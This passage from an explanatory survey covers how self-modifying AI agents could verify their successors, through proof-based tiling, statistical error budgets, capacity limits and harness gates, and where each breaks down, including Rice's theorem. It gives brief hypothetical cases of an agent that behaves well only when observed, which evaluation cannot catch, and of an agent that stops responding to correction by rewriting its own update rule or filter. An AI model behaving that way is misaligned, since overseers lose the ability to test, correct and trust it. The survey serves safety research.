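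The robots can't draw that conclusion, because T_κ does not prove that κ is above 0, let alone a million. They also can't use the method for a goal without a time limit. If S proved that there would never be a flood, the robot could conclude only that there would never be a flood if κ > 0. A robot building this one would need κ > 1, and its own builder κ > 2, so none of them would have the unconditional proof that its rule requires. It is also unclear what an agent would mean by κ, or what believing T_κ would involve. These limitations matter little for an agent whose task lasts a fixed time, but they matter more for the case that motivated the research, an agent that has to keep its goals through an unlimited series of rewrites.

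#### Vingean reflection and a machine-checked version

Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* (2015) set out the wider problem of how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. They argued that the usual model of an agent, an expected-utility maximiser, is unsuited to studying this problem. Calculating an action's expected utility exactly requires working out everything that follows, including each choice the successor will make, which the Vingean principle rules out. They instead studied agents that rely entirely on formal proofs, because proof was the best formal model they had of reasoning about a successor in general terms, though they did not expect real agents to work this way.

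The same year, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* implemented part of this theory in HOL4, a program for constructing and checking proofs in higher-order logic. This logic allows statements about all properties and functions as well as all objects. Fallenstein and Kumar also assumed that a large cardinal exists, which is a set so big that the standard axioms cannot prove there is one. This let them build a model of higher-order logic inside higher-order logic and show that statements mean the same inside the model as outside. Everything the logic proves is true in the model, so the prover could derive "if φ is provable, then φ".

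This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because "provable" here means provable without the extra assumption. The stronger system trusts the weaker one, as T₁ trusts T₀. To avoid running out of levels, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. They used it to build a relative of parametric polymorphism, intended for verifying systems that can replace themselves. They had formalised the rules of proof, but apparently not an executable checker that could apply those rules inside HOL. Later work towards a practical system went slowly.

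### Requiring the successor to keep the same rule

These designs all try to give the agent a reason to believe that its successor, S, will achieve the goal. In the discussion after the 2013 paper, one reader suggested relying only on restrictions instead. The agent would check only that S acts solely on T-proofs of safety and will not build anything without the same restrictions. It could do this by comparing code, for example by requiring S to contain an exact copy of the module that enforces the restrictions.

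Under this design, the robot may act in the world only with a proof that the action will not cause a flood, and may modify itself only with a proof that the successor will still follow both of these rules. The Löbian obstacle does not arise for the second rule, because the robot has to conclude only that S will require proofs, not that S's proofs are true. If the designers trust T, they can conclude for themselves that the proofs are true. They can then reason that the first robot will not cause a flood, that it will build only robots with the same rules, and so on for as many generations as they like.

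The drawback is that every later generation has to use T. If S needed the general fact about hydras and T did not prove it, S could not move to a system that did. The designers could relax the rule by allowing a new system whenever T proves that every proof in that system can be converted into a proof in T. This would permit shorter proofs and faster proof search, but not a stronger system, because a stronger system proves statements that T doesn't.

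The restriction might matter little for pure mathematics, because set theory is enough for almost everything mathematicians do, and designers could include it in T from the start. Fixing the axioms about the world is more dangerous, because every generation would inherit any false axiom and none would be allowed to remove it. An agent without the restriction might correct the mistake, but it would need some other reason to trust the corrected system.

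The design also depends on a boundary between changes to the agent and actions in the world. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to avoid such a boundary because it can lead to the kind of workaround Omohundro described.

*Beyond Vingean Reflection* (2025) applies McFadzean's framework to the same problem, and likewise authorises a change based on what the change preserves, regardless of what the successor is likely to do.

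A restriction that refers to itself can accidentally permit every action. Suppose that, to let an agent inherit approval from its builder, a designer defines an action as acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. By this definition, if T proves that opening the main valve is acceptable, then opening it is acceptable. T can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that opening the valve is acceptable, which makes opening it acceptable whether or not it is safe. The same argument applies to every action.

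### Payor's small tiling result

A definition that refers to itself can still work. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) considers a program that answers whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. The designer wants the program to take the chocolate and to accept a broad range of successors, but every program in any chain of successors must also take the chocolate.

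Call a program good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. The obvious design takes the chocolate and accepts a successor Y if T proves that Y is good. This program is good if T is sound. But before the program can accept a copy of itself, T must prove that every program T proves good is in fact good. For a program that refuses the chocolate, this would mean proving that T never proves a particular falsehood, and therefore that T is consistent, which T cannot prove if it is consistent.

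Payor changes the definition so that a program is good if it takes the chocolate and T *proves* that every successor it accepts is good. The new program accepts Y when T proves that Y is good in this sense. To decide whether to accept a copy of itself, the program checks both conditions. The copy takes the chocolate, and by definition it accepts only successors that T proves good, so the program approves its copy.

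This definition still excludes some programs, unlike the faulty restriction on greenhouse actions. A good program must both take the chocolate and meet the condition on successors, so T cannot prove that a program that refuses chocolate is good unless T is inconsistent. The new program also accepts the original program and every successor the original would have accepted.

Löb's theorem implies that the theory T proves all versions of a self-referential definition equivalent. A reader had objected that such a definition may have many solutions, so two programs built on different ones might not trust each other, but withdrew the objection because of this result.

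Payor's program can prove that each of its successors will have a proof that the next is good, but it cannot conclude that those proofs are correct. A designer who believes that T is sound can use the proofs to show that the whole chain takes the chocolate. As in the purely restrictive design, this relies on an assumption that T cannot prove. Payor's program is more flexible than that design because it accepts successors that provably have a certain property, without requiring them to contain the same code. But it still can't move to a stronger logic. It rejects a program that accepts successors based on proofs in a system stronger than T, because T can't show that all those successors also have proofs in T.

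It even rejects a program that accepts Y when T proves that T *has a proof* that Y is good. Someone who trusts T would consider the two standards equivalent, but T cannot prove that they are. *Working through a small tiling result* describes the method as brittle for this kind of reason. The method depends on inserting an extra layer of proof just before another proof search begins, and a less tidy problem may have nowhere to insert it. Payor credits the basic idea to a suggestion made 13 years earlier.

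Löb's theorem can sometimes produce trust in successors instead of blocking it. If an agent can prove that its successors will succeed whenever their success is provable, then by Löb's theorem it can prove that they will succeed. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* tests this argument on a chain of agents, each of which can quit, continue the chain or explode. The argument works if an agent considers continuing early enough. If it has to consider exploding before it has correctly estimated the outcome of continuing, it fails to trust itself. The argument is a poor basis for approving successors because an agent's safety should not depend on the order in which it considers its options.

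### Do agents that reason by probability face the obstacle?

Almost no practical agent acts only on proofs. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. The theorem's proof requires an exact step from "T proves X" to X. An agent that becomes 99% confident in X when it learns that its successor believes X does not take that step, so the proof fails. But Armstrong did not show that a probabilistic agent would approve its successor. Demski and colleagues prove a result of that kind for updateless agents, under strong assumptions.

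Relying on probability instead of proof also makes an agent vulnerable to withheld information. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered an agent with two parts, an untrusted one that suggests actions with supporting proofs and a trusted one that checks them. If the untrusted part withholds information, the agent may miss a good action, but it never accepts a bad one, because new facts don't invalidate a valid proof. This protection is lost if the agent instead accepts any bet with an expected payoff of at least $20. A bet on a fair coin that pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails has an expected payoff of $30. If the untrusted part has observed that the coin landed tails but doesn't report it, the checker will accept the bet even though it will pay only $10.

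Yudkowsky and Herreshoff patched this by requiring the successor to observe every uncertain quantity before it acts. In the patched system, the successor cannot assign a probability to anything it has not yet observed, even though reasoning about unobserved things is the main reason to use probability.

They also could not find a satisfactory rule for pursuing expected utility. A satisficer may waste an excellent opportunity. With a threshold of 2 × 10¹⁵ and an available option worth 10¹⁶, it might choose a lottery with a 30% chance of gaining 10¹⁶, a 60% chance of nothing and a 10% chance of *losing* 10¹⁶, because the expected value exactly meets the threshold. An agent that takes any improvement on its current plan has a different weakness. If it is meant to save humanity from an asteroid and first thinks of a way to save 1,000 people and then shut down, it will do that and never look for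 a way to save billions. (The Gödel machine avoids this mistake by comparing each rewrite with the value of searching further.)

#### Why tiling with logical inductors is hard

Demski and colleagues suggest using logical induction as the basis for agents with limited time to think. Logical induction provides a kind of self-trust, because a logical inductor gradually learns to expect its future probabilities to agree with its present ones. If it supposes that its later self will assign X a probability of 70%, it comes to assign X about 70% too.

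One tiling theorem uses this property. It concerns an agent that chooses 0 or 1 on every turn and whose utility depends on the whole infinite series of choices. The agent estimates the utility of each choice with a logical inductor and picks the one with the higher estimate. It could also let another algorithm, B, choose for the next k turns. The theorem states that for any fixed k, the agent's expected gain from switching to B tends to zero or becomes negative as the turns go by. The gain is measured relative to how much the current choice can still affect utility, because later choices matter less and less and the result would otherwise be trivial.

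The theorem requires that the agent can calculate B's choices ahead of time. The proof fails if B reacts to its surroundings in a complicated way or uses the inductor's future estimates. The agent can therefore compare itself with algorithms simple enough to simulate, but the Vingean principle is about successors that it can't simulate.

k also cannot grow with time. To trust itself for k turns, the agent relies on k approximations, each of which eventually becomes accurate. If k increases every turn, the agent keeps adding new approximations before they are accurate, and there may never be a turn on which all of them are good enough. For example, the agent might know that its best plan is to swim to a distant island, yet stay on the beach because it isn't sure it would keep swimming.

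The proof also assumes that the agent's estimates stay accurate even after up to k turns in which it did not act as it normally would. A logical inductor learns to predict the results of the agent's usual actions, but it gets little evidence about actions the agent rarely takes, which probably include rewriting its own code. The model also excludes other agents that predict this one, because the agent's utility depends only on the choices it makes.

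#### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Some critics doubt that the obstacle would affect any useful agent. Programmers routinely prove facts about programs, even though no method works for every program, and an agent can choose a successor that is easy to analyse. The greenhouse robot could divide the greenhouse's possible states into a few hundred groups, list every group that S's actions might lead to from each one, and check that none of the listed groups includes a flooded state. A computer can always complete such a check, and the robot doesn't have to trust S's reasoning. The critics also note that human reasoning does not seem to face the obstacle, and that those who consider the obstacle important have given no concrete example of a realistic system that does.

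Defenders reply that this method requires the agent to understand how its successor works. The first robot cannot analyse the millionth, which the 999,999th will design using principles that the first would not understand. It can only reason that the millionth is safe because the 999,999th builds only safe robots, and so on back to the first. This reasoning assumes that the later robots' proofs are correct. The designers make the same inference when they conclude that an agent that demands proofs is safe, so it would be odd if the agent could not make it too. The critics are probably right about a few well-understood rewrites, but their method does not extend to the long chain of successors that worries the defenders.

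The defenders also argue that small risks add up over many changes. An agent that makes a billion changes to itself would need a risk of about one in 100 billion per change to keep the total below 1%. Fallible, human-like reasoning seems unable to provide that much confidence, and formal proof is the only method the defenders know of that might. Their estimate assumes that the agent must make a billion separate changes and that it can't detect and undo a bad one.

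A reader of Payor's post suggested allowing each generation a small risk that shrinks fast enough to keep the total low, much as designers could shrink the risk tolerance in McFadzean's framework. Payor agreed that a realistic agent might well rely on high probabilities, but asked what reason it would have to trust them. The best answer Payor knows of is logical induction, which guarantees that badly founded estimates have a finite total effect over infinite time. An agent's estimates may still be wrong when it chooses its successor.

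## Can statistical tests and capacity limits replace proof?

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses benchmark scores in place of proofs. It is a coding agent built around a fixed language model. In each round, the system picks a version of the agent from an archive, has it rewrite its own code, and scores the result on programming benchmarks. New versions that can still edit code join the archive, and higher-scoring versions are more likely to be picked for later rewrites. The system raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, from 20% to 50%.

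That gain is too large to be luck, but a small gain could be. Suppose an agent can solve half of all tasks and a rewrite leaves its ability unchanged. If each version attempts 100 random tasks, the rewritten version scores higher about 47% of the time. If the rewrite lowers the agent's ability by three percentage points, the new version still scores higher about 31% of the time. An archive reduces the damage because the search can return to an older version, but it doesn't limit how often such mistakes happen. A guarantee would have to bound the chance of a mistake over the whole series of rewrites.

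### An error budget for the whole run

Wu, Yin and colleagues propose such a guarantee in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, which they first posted in October 2025 and substantially revised in September 2026.

Let U(s) be the average score, between 0 and 1, that version s of the agent would get on tasks from a fixed distribution. The agent makes a false commitment if it replaces s with a candidate c for which U(c) ≤ U(s). The designers choose a limit δ, such as 5%, on the chance that the agent ever does this.

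The agent may search for candidates in any way and use development data to pick the most promising one. It then freezes the candidate, the scoring rule and the test, and reserves part of the error budget. It draws the data for deciding whether to adopt the candidate only after these steps. Wu and colleagues call this stage confirmation. It needs fresh data because a candidate picked for its high score probably got part of that score by luck. The agent uses up the reserved part of the budget even if the candidate fails.

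Testing every candidate at the usual 5% level would not be enough. If 40 candidates in a row are useless and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The kth test therefore gets its own error level α_k, and all the levels together must add up to no more than δ. One suitable rule is

α_k = 0.05/(k(k + 1)),

which allows an error of 2.5% in the first test, 0.83% in the second and 0.42% in the third. The first n levels add up to 0.05 × n/(n + 1), which stays below 5% however many tests the agent runs.

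The main theorem assumes that the kth test passes a useless or harmful candidate with probability at most α_k, given everything that happened before it. The chance of any false commitment in the whole run is then at most δ. The proof adds up the probabilities, so the tests don't have to be independent. This matters because earlier tests helped shape the agent that produces each candidate. If U stays the same and the agent changes only by adopting candidates that pass, then with probability at least 1 − δ, U never falls during the run.

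The paper's original rule was α_k = 6δ/(π²k²), which gives 3.0%, 0.76% and 0.34% for the first three tests if δ is 5%. It is called Confirm-Triggered Harmonic Spending because the agent spends budget only when it opens a confirmation test, not whenever it thinks of a change. The revised paper presents the rule as one of several options, with no general advantage.

The risk tolerance in McFadzean's framework has a physical lower limit, but a statistical error level does not, because the agent can keep lowering it by collecting more data.

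The agent can also check its evidence as the data come in, if the test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and, on each fresh task, stakes a quarter of their money on the candidate beating the current version. A win multiplies the money by 1.25, a loss by 0.75, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better, the gambler can't expect to make money, and their chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. In the first test, the agent can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the gambler reaches $40. The third test requires $240 and the tenth requires $2,200.

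### What the budget costs

Stricter tests need more data. For a simple test with a fixed sample size, Wu and colleagues show that an agent will detect an improvement of μ with probability at least 1 − β if it makes more than

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))²

comparisons between the candidate and the current version. To have a 90% chance of detecting a two-point improvement (μ = 0.02), the agent needs about 59,000 comparisons in the first test and about 126,000 in the hundredth. A long run is therefore not very expensive in itself. Small improvements are, because halving μ quadruples the number of comparisons.

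Wu and colleagues tested the method on a program that approximates 36 integrals and repeatedly adjusts how finely it divides them. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When the program adopted any change that looked better on eight sample tasks, 76.5% of the runs included at least one false commitment. With the error budget, none did, and the program ended up solving 77.7% of the tasks instead of 75.8%, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. Confirming every candidate at a flat 5% level also produced no errors and did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons. In this experiment, dividing the budget added no benefit beyond that of confirming changes on fresh data.

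In artificial runs that mixed helpful, useless and harmful candidates, the budget reduced the share of runs with a false commitment from 3.4–4.0% to 0.15–0.20%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of useless changes, since the flat 5% tests had almost never accepted a harmful one. The budget also made the agent miss many helpful changes. When the largest available improvements were small, the agent accepted 0.32 helpful changes per run instead of 1.30, and its total improvement fell by about three quarters. This is a poor trade if useless changes do no harm, but it makes more sense if a single bad change could do serious damage.

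These losses were partly due to a weak test. For an improvement of 0.10, the test had only a 4.6% chance of accepting the tenth candidate. But even the best possible test with the same error level and the same 512 observations would have accepted it at most 14.6% of the time, so a better test alone would not have solved the problem.

In the paper's one complete learning run, the system trained three copies of an image classifier with different learning rates and chose the one that did best on development data as the candidate. It then compared the candidate with its parent on 25,000 random draws from a pool of about 50,000 images. Only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws, and only the parent on 954, so the system adopted the candidate. It then trained three more copies from the new version. The best of these was 0.43 percentage points better on development data, but the counts in the comparison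 were 401 for the candidate and 405 for the parent, so the system kept the parent. The run shows that the procedure works, though a test with a fixed 5% significance threshold would have made the same two decisions.

The revised paper treats its older learning experiments as only exploratory. Graphs for CIFAR-10, an image-recognition benchmark, and LunarLander, a simulated landing task, labelled candidates as accepted even though the plotted bounds did not establish an improvement. The authors deserve credit for applying their own standard to these results, and the mistake shows how easily people can read a promising average as a guarantee.

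An agent with an error budget may also stop improving. Wu and colleagues prove that if every test uses at most a fixed number of win-or-lose comparisons, the agent will almost surely accept only finitely many changes, even if good ones remain. The result barely constrains when the agent will stop, because with 512 comparisons per test the bound on the expected number of accepted changes is 2⁵¹² × δ.

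A more lenient test could accept any candidate that is not much worse than the current version. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this approach for medical prediction models in 2021 and found that small deteriorations can accumulate, which they called bio-creep. For example, if each approved change can lower performance by one percentage point, ten changes can lower it by ten points.

Even a strict statistical test establishes less than a Gödel machine's proof, which covers the agent's whole future. The test compares only two frozen versions of the agent on one set of tasks. A rewrite can pass it and still make the agent worse at finding further improvements, for example by damaging its ability to learn.

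### When growth destroys the ability to learn

In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study which self-modifications preserve an agent's ability to learn. In their model, the agent chooses from a family of hypotheses, which are rules such as "the plants need water if the temperature is above 25°C". They call a family learnable if some fixed number of examples is enough to find a nearly optimal hypothesis with high probability, whatever distribution the examples come from.

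Whether this is possible depends on how flexible the family is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of examples on which the family can match every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Rules of the form "water if the temperature is above X" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can match either answer for a single day but can't match "yes" on the cooler of two days and "no" on the warmer one.

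Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a learner that keeps raising the degree of its polynomials. Suppose a greenhouse robot predicts that the plants need water whenever a polynomial in the temperature is positive. Polynomials of degree at most d can change sign up to d times, so they can match any pattern of answers on d + 1 different temperatures, and their VC dimension is d + 1. If the robot has records for 20 days with different temperatures, a polynomial of degree at most 19 can match all of them, even if the answers came from coin tosses. The robot then makes no errors on its records, but this is no evidence that it will be right on day 21.

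Polynomials of any fixed degree are still learnable, but the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the VC dimension. If the robot can raise the degree without limit, no fixed number of examples is enough for every version it could become.

The policy-reachable family contains every hypothesis available to any version of itself that the agent could reach by following its own decision rule. Wang and colleagues' main theorem is that the agent's learning problem stays learnable if and only if this family has a finite VC dimension. If the dimension is finite, the standard results of learning theory apply to every version at once, but if it is infinite, the standard lower bounds rule out any guarantee that covers all distributions.

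The paper originally limited the VC dimension of each reachable version of the learner separately. The revised paper corrects this mistake by considering all reachable hypotheses together. Suppose every version of a learner contains just one hypothesis, a memorised table of answers. Each version has a VC dimension of 0 because it can match only one pattern, but the learner can match any pattern by choosing which version to become.

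An agent may increase its own utility by crossing this limit. Wang and colleagues consider an agent whose utility rises with its fit to the data it already has and also includes a bonus for capacity. If it can always find a change that increases its capacity without worsening the fit, it will accept such changes forever. The proof relies mainly on the capacity bonus, which few designers would include on purpose. But the polynomial robot can reach degree 19 without a bonus if its utility depends only on matching its records.

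One objection is that modern neural networks often work well on new data despite having far more capacity than this theory recommends. The first version of the paper replied that one oversized model may be fine, but that the risk builds up over hundreds of changes. In its simulations, an agent that kept expanding its hypothesis family reached a test loss of 0.409, while one with a capacity limit reached 0.350. The revised version contains no experiments. The simulations show that unlimited growth can do harm, but the theorem doesn't show that it will. Without a finite VC dimension, the agent loses a guarantee that covers every possible distribution, but it may still learn well from the data it encounters.

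### Two gates

To keep an agent within the limit, Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it passes two gates:

- *Validation.* The error on a separate validation set must fall by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the smallest improvement the designers want to accept.
- *Capacity.* The new version's hypotheses must belong to a family that the designers fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K.

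The designers choose ε so that, with high probability, every hypothesis in the permitted family has a validation error within ε of its true error. The current version's measured error may be too high by up to ε, and the new version's may be too low by up to ε, so a measured improvement of at least 2ε + τ means a real improvement of at least τ. If the agent starts with an error of 30% and τ is one percentage point, it can accept at most 30 changes.

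The two gates handle repeated testing differently from the error budget. Because ε covers every permitted hypothesis at once, the agent can use the same validation set for any number of changes, as long as the designers set K, ε and τ before seeing it. The tests don't need to get stricter with each change, but the designers have to allow for every possible candidate at the start.

The number of validation examples needed depends on the capacity limit K. The theorem makes ε proportional to √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where n is the size of the validation set and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The following examples assume, for illustration, that the constant of proportionality is 1 and δ is 5%. An agent that gives yes-or-no answers and can change only 20 on/off settings has about a million possible versions, and their combined VC dimension is at most 20. It needs about 230,000 validation examples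 to bring ε down to one percentage point. For a neural network with a billion weights, the capacity estimate in the paper's first version is about 20 billion, and the same precision would require about 200 trillion examples. The rule is therefore practical for small, well-defined changes but not for certifying changes to a large network's weights.

The revised paper also weakens the claim about the agent's final hypothesis. This hypothesis will be close to the best one available to the agent's final version, but not necessarily to the best in the permitted family. For example, the greenhouse robot might keep using simple temperature thresholds even though a permitted polynomial would do much better.

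Changes to other parts of an agent can affect its learning too. Wang and colleagues prove that replacing the learning algorithm cannot make a family with an infinite VC dimension learnable. If the dimension is finite, replacing the algorithm preserves the guarantee as long as the new one still picks the hypothesis that best fits the data. But an agent can lose the ability to learn even a simple family by moving to hardware with too little memory. If the robot has only 100 possible internal states, it can distinguish at most 100 temperature thresholds, however many examples it gets. A capacity limit doesn't prevent this, because the family of thresholds still has a VC dimension of 1.

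The guarantee also requires either that the agent can't change the gates or that every permitted change to them preserves the same limit on capacity. Wu and colleagues similarly place the evaluator, the confirmation data and the record of the error budget in a layer that candidates can't modify.

The position paper *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* also calls for a capacity limit, and it argues more broadly that an agent must not control its own hypothesis space, its update rule or the filter that determines which edits it may make. An agent that controls its update rule can stop responding to corrective feedback, and one that controls the filter can approve that change as well as unlimited growth in its capacity.

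The results of Wang and colleagues support this position if "control" means the freedom to make any change at all. They don't support a complete ban on changing these components, since an agent can choose among permitted hypothesis families, switch to another algorithm that fits the data equally well, or edit its filter in ways that preserve the limit. The choice between a ban and a limit is mostly practical. Checking that a component hasn't changed is easier than checking that every change preserves some property, but an agent under a ban can't improve a badly designed component.

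### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Many current agents change only their harness, which is the prompts, code, tools and control logic around a fixed language model. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study when a change that fixes an agent's failures also improves its overall performance. Such a change may make the agent worse at tasks it used to solve.

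Let Z be the share of attempts that currently fail. Let L be the amount by which better results on the failures raise the average score, and let D be the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks the agent previously solved. Then

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D.

Suppose the agent fails 40% of the time. A new tool raises its average score by 0.05 by fixing failures, and its results on previously solved tasks change by an average of 0.05. The overall gain is then at least 0.05 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.02. Cai and colleagues accept a change only if their estimate of this lower bound stays above zero after allowing for sampling error. They also call their rule "Two-Gate", but its gates require enough improvement on failures and little enough change elsewhere, with no capacity limit.

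If the designers divide an error budget over the steps, the guaranteed gains add up across the run with high probability. But this doesn't ensure further gains. Cai and colleagues prove that, if the effects of later updates are unrestricted, nothing an agent measures at the first step guarantees that it will be able to improve at any later step.

The proof uses an agent with four equally common tasks, of which it solves only the last. Its first update also solves the first task, which doubles its score from 25% to 50%. Two possible worlds are identical up to this point, including every candidate the agent could have tested. In one, the updated agent proposes a change that solves the second task and raises its score to 75%. In the other, every change it proposes has no effect, and its score stays at 50% forever. No test at the first step could have distinguished the two worlds, because they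 differ only in what happens when the agent applies a second update.

The agent in this example never gets worse because the gate rejects the useless changes, but the gate can't protect the agent's ability to find useful ones. The result also depends on later updates being unrestricted, so guarantees may still be possible for agents whose updates have known effects. For future work, Cai and colleagues propose identifying the conditions under which updates preserve later opportunities.

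Their rule also can't approve any change once the agent has too few failures left to fix, because it treats the entire permitted change on solved tasks as a possible loss that the gains must outweigh. Suppose each task simply succeeds or fails, the rule permits an average change of 0.05 on solved tasks, and sampling error adds 0.02. The rule then can't approve any further change once the agent's failure rate is below about 6.7%. Cai and colleagues also give a second rule that can approve changes at higher scores because it uses the candidate's measured losses instead of the permitted maximum. Even so, as the score approaches its upper limit, every reliable method needs more and more evaluations in the worst case.

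In an experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, a cautious gate may have rejected many useful changes. A fixed language model generated 288 candidate changes to a problem-solving harness, and the gate approved two, using 48 validation tasks for each group of candidates. When Cai and colleagues re-evaluated the candidates on separate tasks, about a third appeared to meet the target for improvement and retention. Many of these may not have been improvements overall, because the target allowed an average change of 0.50 on previously solved tasks. But further testing did confirm a gain for one rejected candidate. It had seemed to improve the average score by 0.146 by fixing failures, but the gate required a confirmed gain of 0.05 and could confirm only 0.038 with so few validation tasks.

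### Data that change with the agent

All three guarantees assume that the test data represent the tasks the agent will face. Wang and colleagues assume that every example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Wu and colleagues allow somewhat more general sampling, but the test must be valid for each candidate, and their claim that U never falls requires the definition of U to stay the same. These conditions are easy to meet on a benchmark. In their image experiment, Wu and colleagues drew images independently at random from a fixed pool. The guarantee covers only that pool, and an agent can improve its score there without getting better at recognising new images.

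The assumption is much less plausible for an agent at work. If the greenhouse robot tests a new watering routine in July, its data don't show how the routine will perform in January. Measurements from consecutive days also aren't independent, because a plant that the robot watered yesterday needs less water today. A thousand such days may contain much less information than the formulas assume, which makes the test accept changes too easily.

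Self-modification adds a further difficulty because it can change which tasks the agent is given. If a coding agent improves, its users may start giving it harder problems, and the new version could be worse than the old one on those problems. The tasks can shift in this way even if nothing else changes.

Cai and colleagues show how much a shift in the task distribution can reduce an agent's guaranteed gain. They measure the shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any set of tasks. The agent must subtract the shift at every step from its guaranteed total gain. Suppose it makes ten changes that each guarantee a gain of 0.01, for a total of 0.10. If the distribution shifts by 0.02 at each step, the agent must subtract 0.20, so it is no longer guaranteed any gain. This is a worst case, since most shifts won't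 be concentrated on exactly the tasks where the agent is weakest. To apply this correction to shifts that the agent itself causes, designers must bound them before adopting the change, when they have no data about how users will respond.

Wu and colleagues warn that splitting a run into periods with separate error budgets doesn't solve the problem of distribution shift, because each new distribution needs its own argument that the samples represent it. They also note that *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* doesn't prove that its agent is safe when the agent's own changes shift the distribution. Testing again after each shift can reduce the danger, but until the new test the agent relies on a guarantee that no longer applies.

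### What a good score leaves open

Even with perfect data, these methods protect only what the designers measure, and none of them checks the agent's goals. The error budget protects the average score, the two gates protect predictive accuracy and the ability to learn, and the harness rule protects average reward over users' tasks.

A change can raise the average score and still cause rare disasters, which Wu and colleagues explicitly exclude from their guarantee. Suppose a new watering routine raises the greenhouse robot's daily score by 0.01 but floods the greenhouse once every 1,000 days. If a flooded day scores 0, the floods lower the average by at most 0.001, so the change passes the test. The designers could make one flood count the same as 1,000 lost days. But the score has to stay between 0 and 1, so the difference between a good and a bad ordinary day would shrink by a factor of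 about 1,000. With Wu and colleagues' simple test, the robot would then need about a million times as much data to detect the same improvement in ordinary watering.

Two versions with different goals can also behave identically throughout the evaluation. For example, the robot might adopt the goal of watering the plants only when a person is in the greenhouse. If someone is always present during the tests, this version scores as well as one whose goal is to keep the plants healthy. More data of the same kind won't reveal the difference, because the two versions act differently only when the greenhouse is empty. If the new version also waters slightly faster and the score rewards speed, a larger sample only makes it more certain that the gate will accept it.

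## Can a general checker tell admissible changes from inadmissible ones?

A robot that waters the plants only when someone is watching can pass every test that people observe, but its code differs from that of a robot that always waters them. A checker that reads the code might therefore catch what a test misses. This works well for some properties, but if a property depends on what the code does when it runs, no checker can give the right answer for every change an agent might propose.

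### Rice's theorem

A property of programs is behavioural if any two programs that always give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

An algorithm that could tell whether any given program ever takes a certain action would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. No algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given greenhouse controller ever opens the main valve. To find out whether some program A stops, a programmer could write a controller that first runs A and then opens the valve. This controller opens the valve if and only if A stops, so checking the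 controller would also show whether A stops.

If designers define the protected core by behaviour, a change preserves the core when the resulting program has a certain behavioural property. By Rice's theorem, no gate can correctly decide a nontrivial property of this kind for all new code, and McFadzean cites the theorem for this reason. Part of his core concerns an agent's inner workings, such as the requirement that every irreversible change pass through the agent's evaluation. Rice's theorem does not strictly cover this requirement, because one program could meet it while another with identical outputs does not. But a program could run any given program and bypass the evaluation only if that program halts, so a perfect detector of bypasses would solve the halting problem.

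By contrast, a gate can always check properties of the program's text, such as whether new code is shorter than a million characters, contains an exact copy of the old safety module or sets gate_enabled to false. These checks help only as far as the text determines the behaviour. A copy of the safety module does nothing if the new code never calls it. A text check can also be too strict. If it forbids the command "open the main valve" anywhere in the code, it will reject a harmless program that contains the command only in a branch that never runs.

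*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. Let Φ be a fixed procedure that turns any program x into its successor Φ(x), and let P be a safety property. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) agree on P (both have it or both lack it). The paper concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after its next change, and that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

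That conclusion does not follow, because the theorem also covers programs that never had P. In the paper's example, P is "gives an output for every input", and Φ produces a program that gives no output for any input except possibly 0. Every program with P therefore loses it, and an algorithm that always answers "it will lose P" is right about all of them. The gate's problem remains even without that argument, because Rice's theorem applies directly to any gate that must check arbitrary code.

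### A program that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

*The Self-Improvement Problem* shows how to construct a change that a given gate will judge wrongly. Let J(p) be the true score of program p, which may be impossible to compute. A gate V receives the current program p and a candidate q, and always reaches a verdict. It is

- *sound* if J(q) > J(p) whenever V accepts q;
- *complete* if V accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p).

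No gate is both, even for a very simple score (Theorem 1). Let J(p) be 1 if p stops and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise.

For the proof, let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. Given any gate V, let q be the program that does the following on input 0:

1. It runs V on the pair (p, q).
2. It outputs 0 if V accepts q, and 1 if V rejects q.

The program q has to refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. Since V always returns an answer, q always stops.

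If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is better than p, so V is not complete.

The same construction works for any score that depends only on behaviour, as long as some program scores higher than another. It also works for a gate that protects a behavioural core. Here, q behaves like the present agent if the gate rejects it, and like an agent without the core if the gate accepts it.

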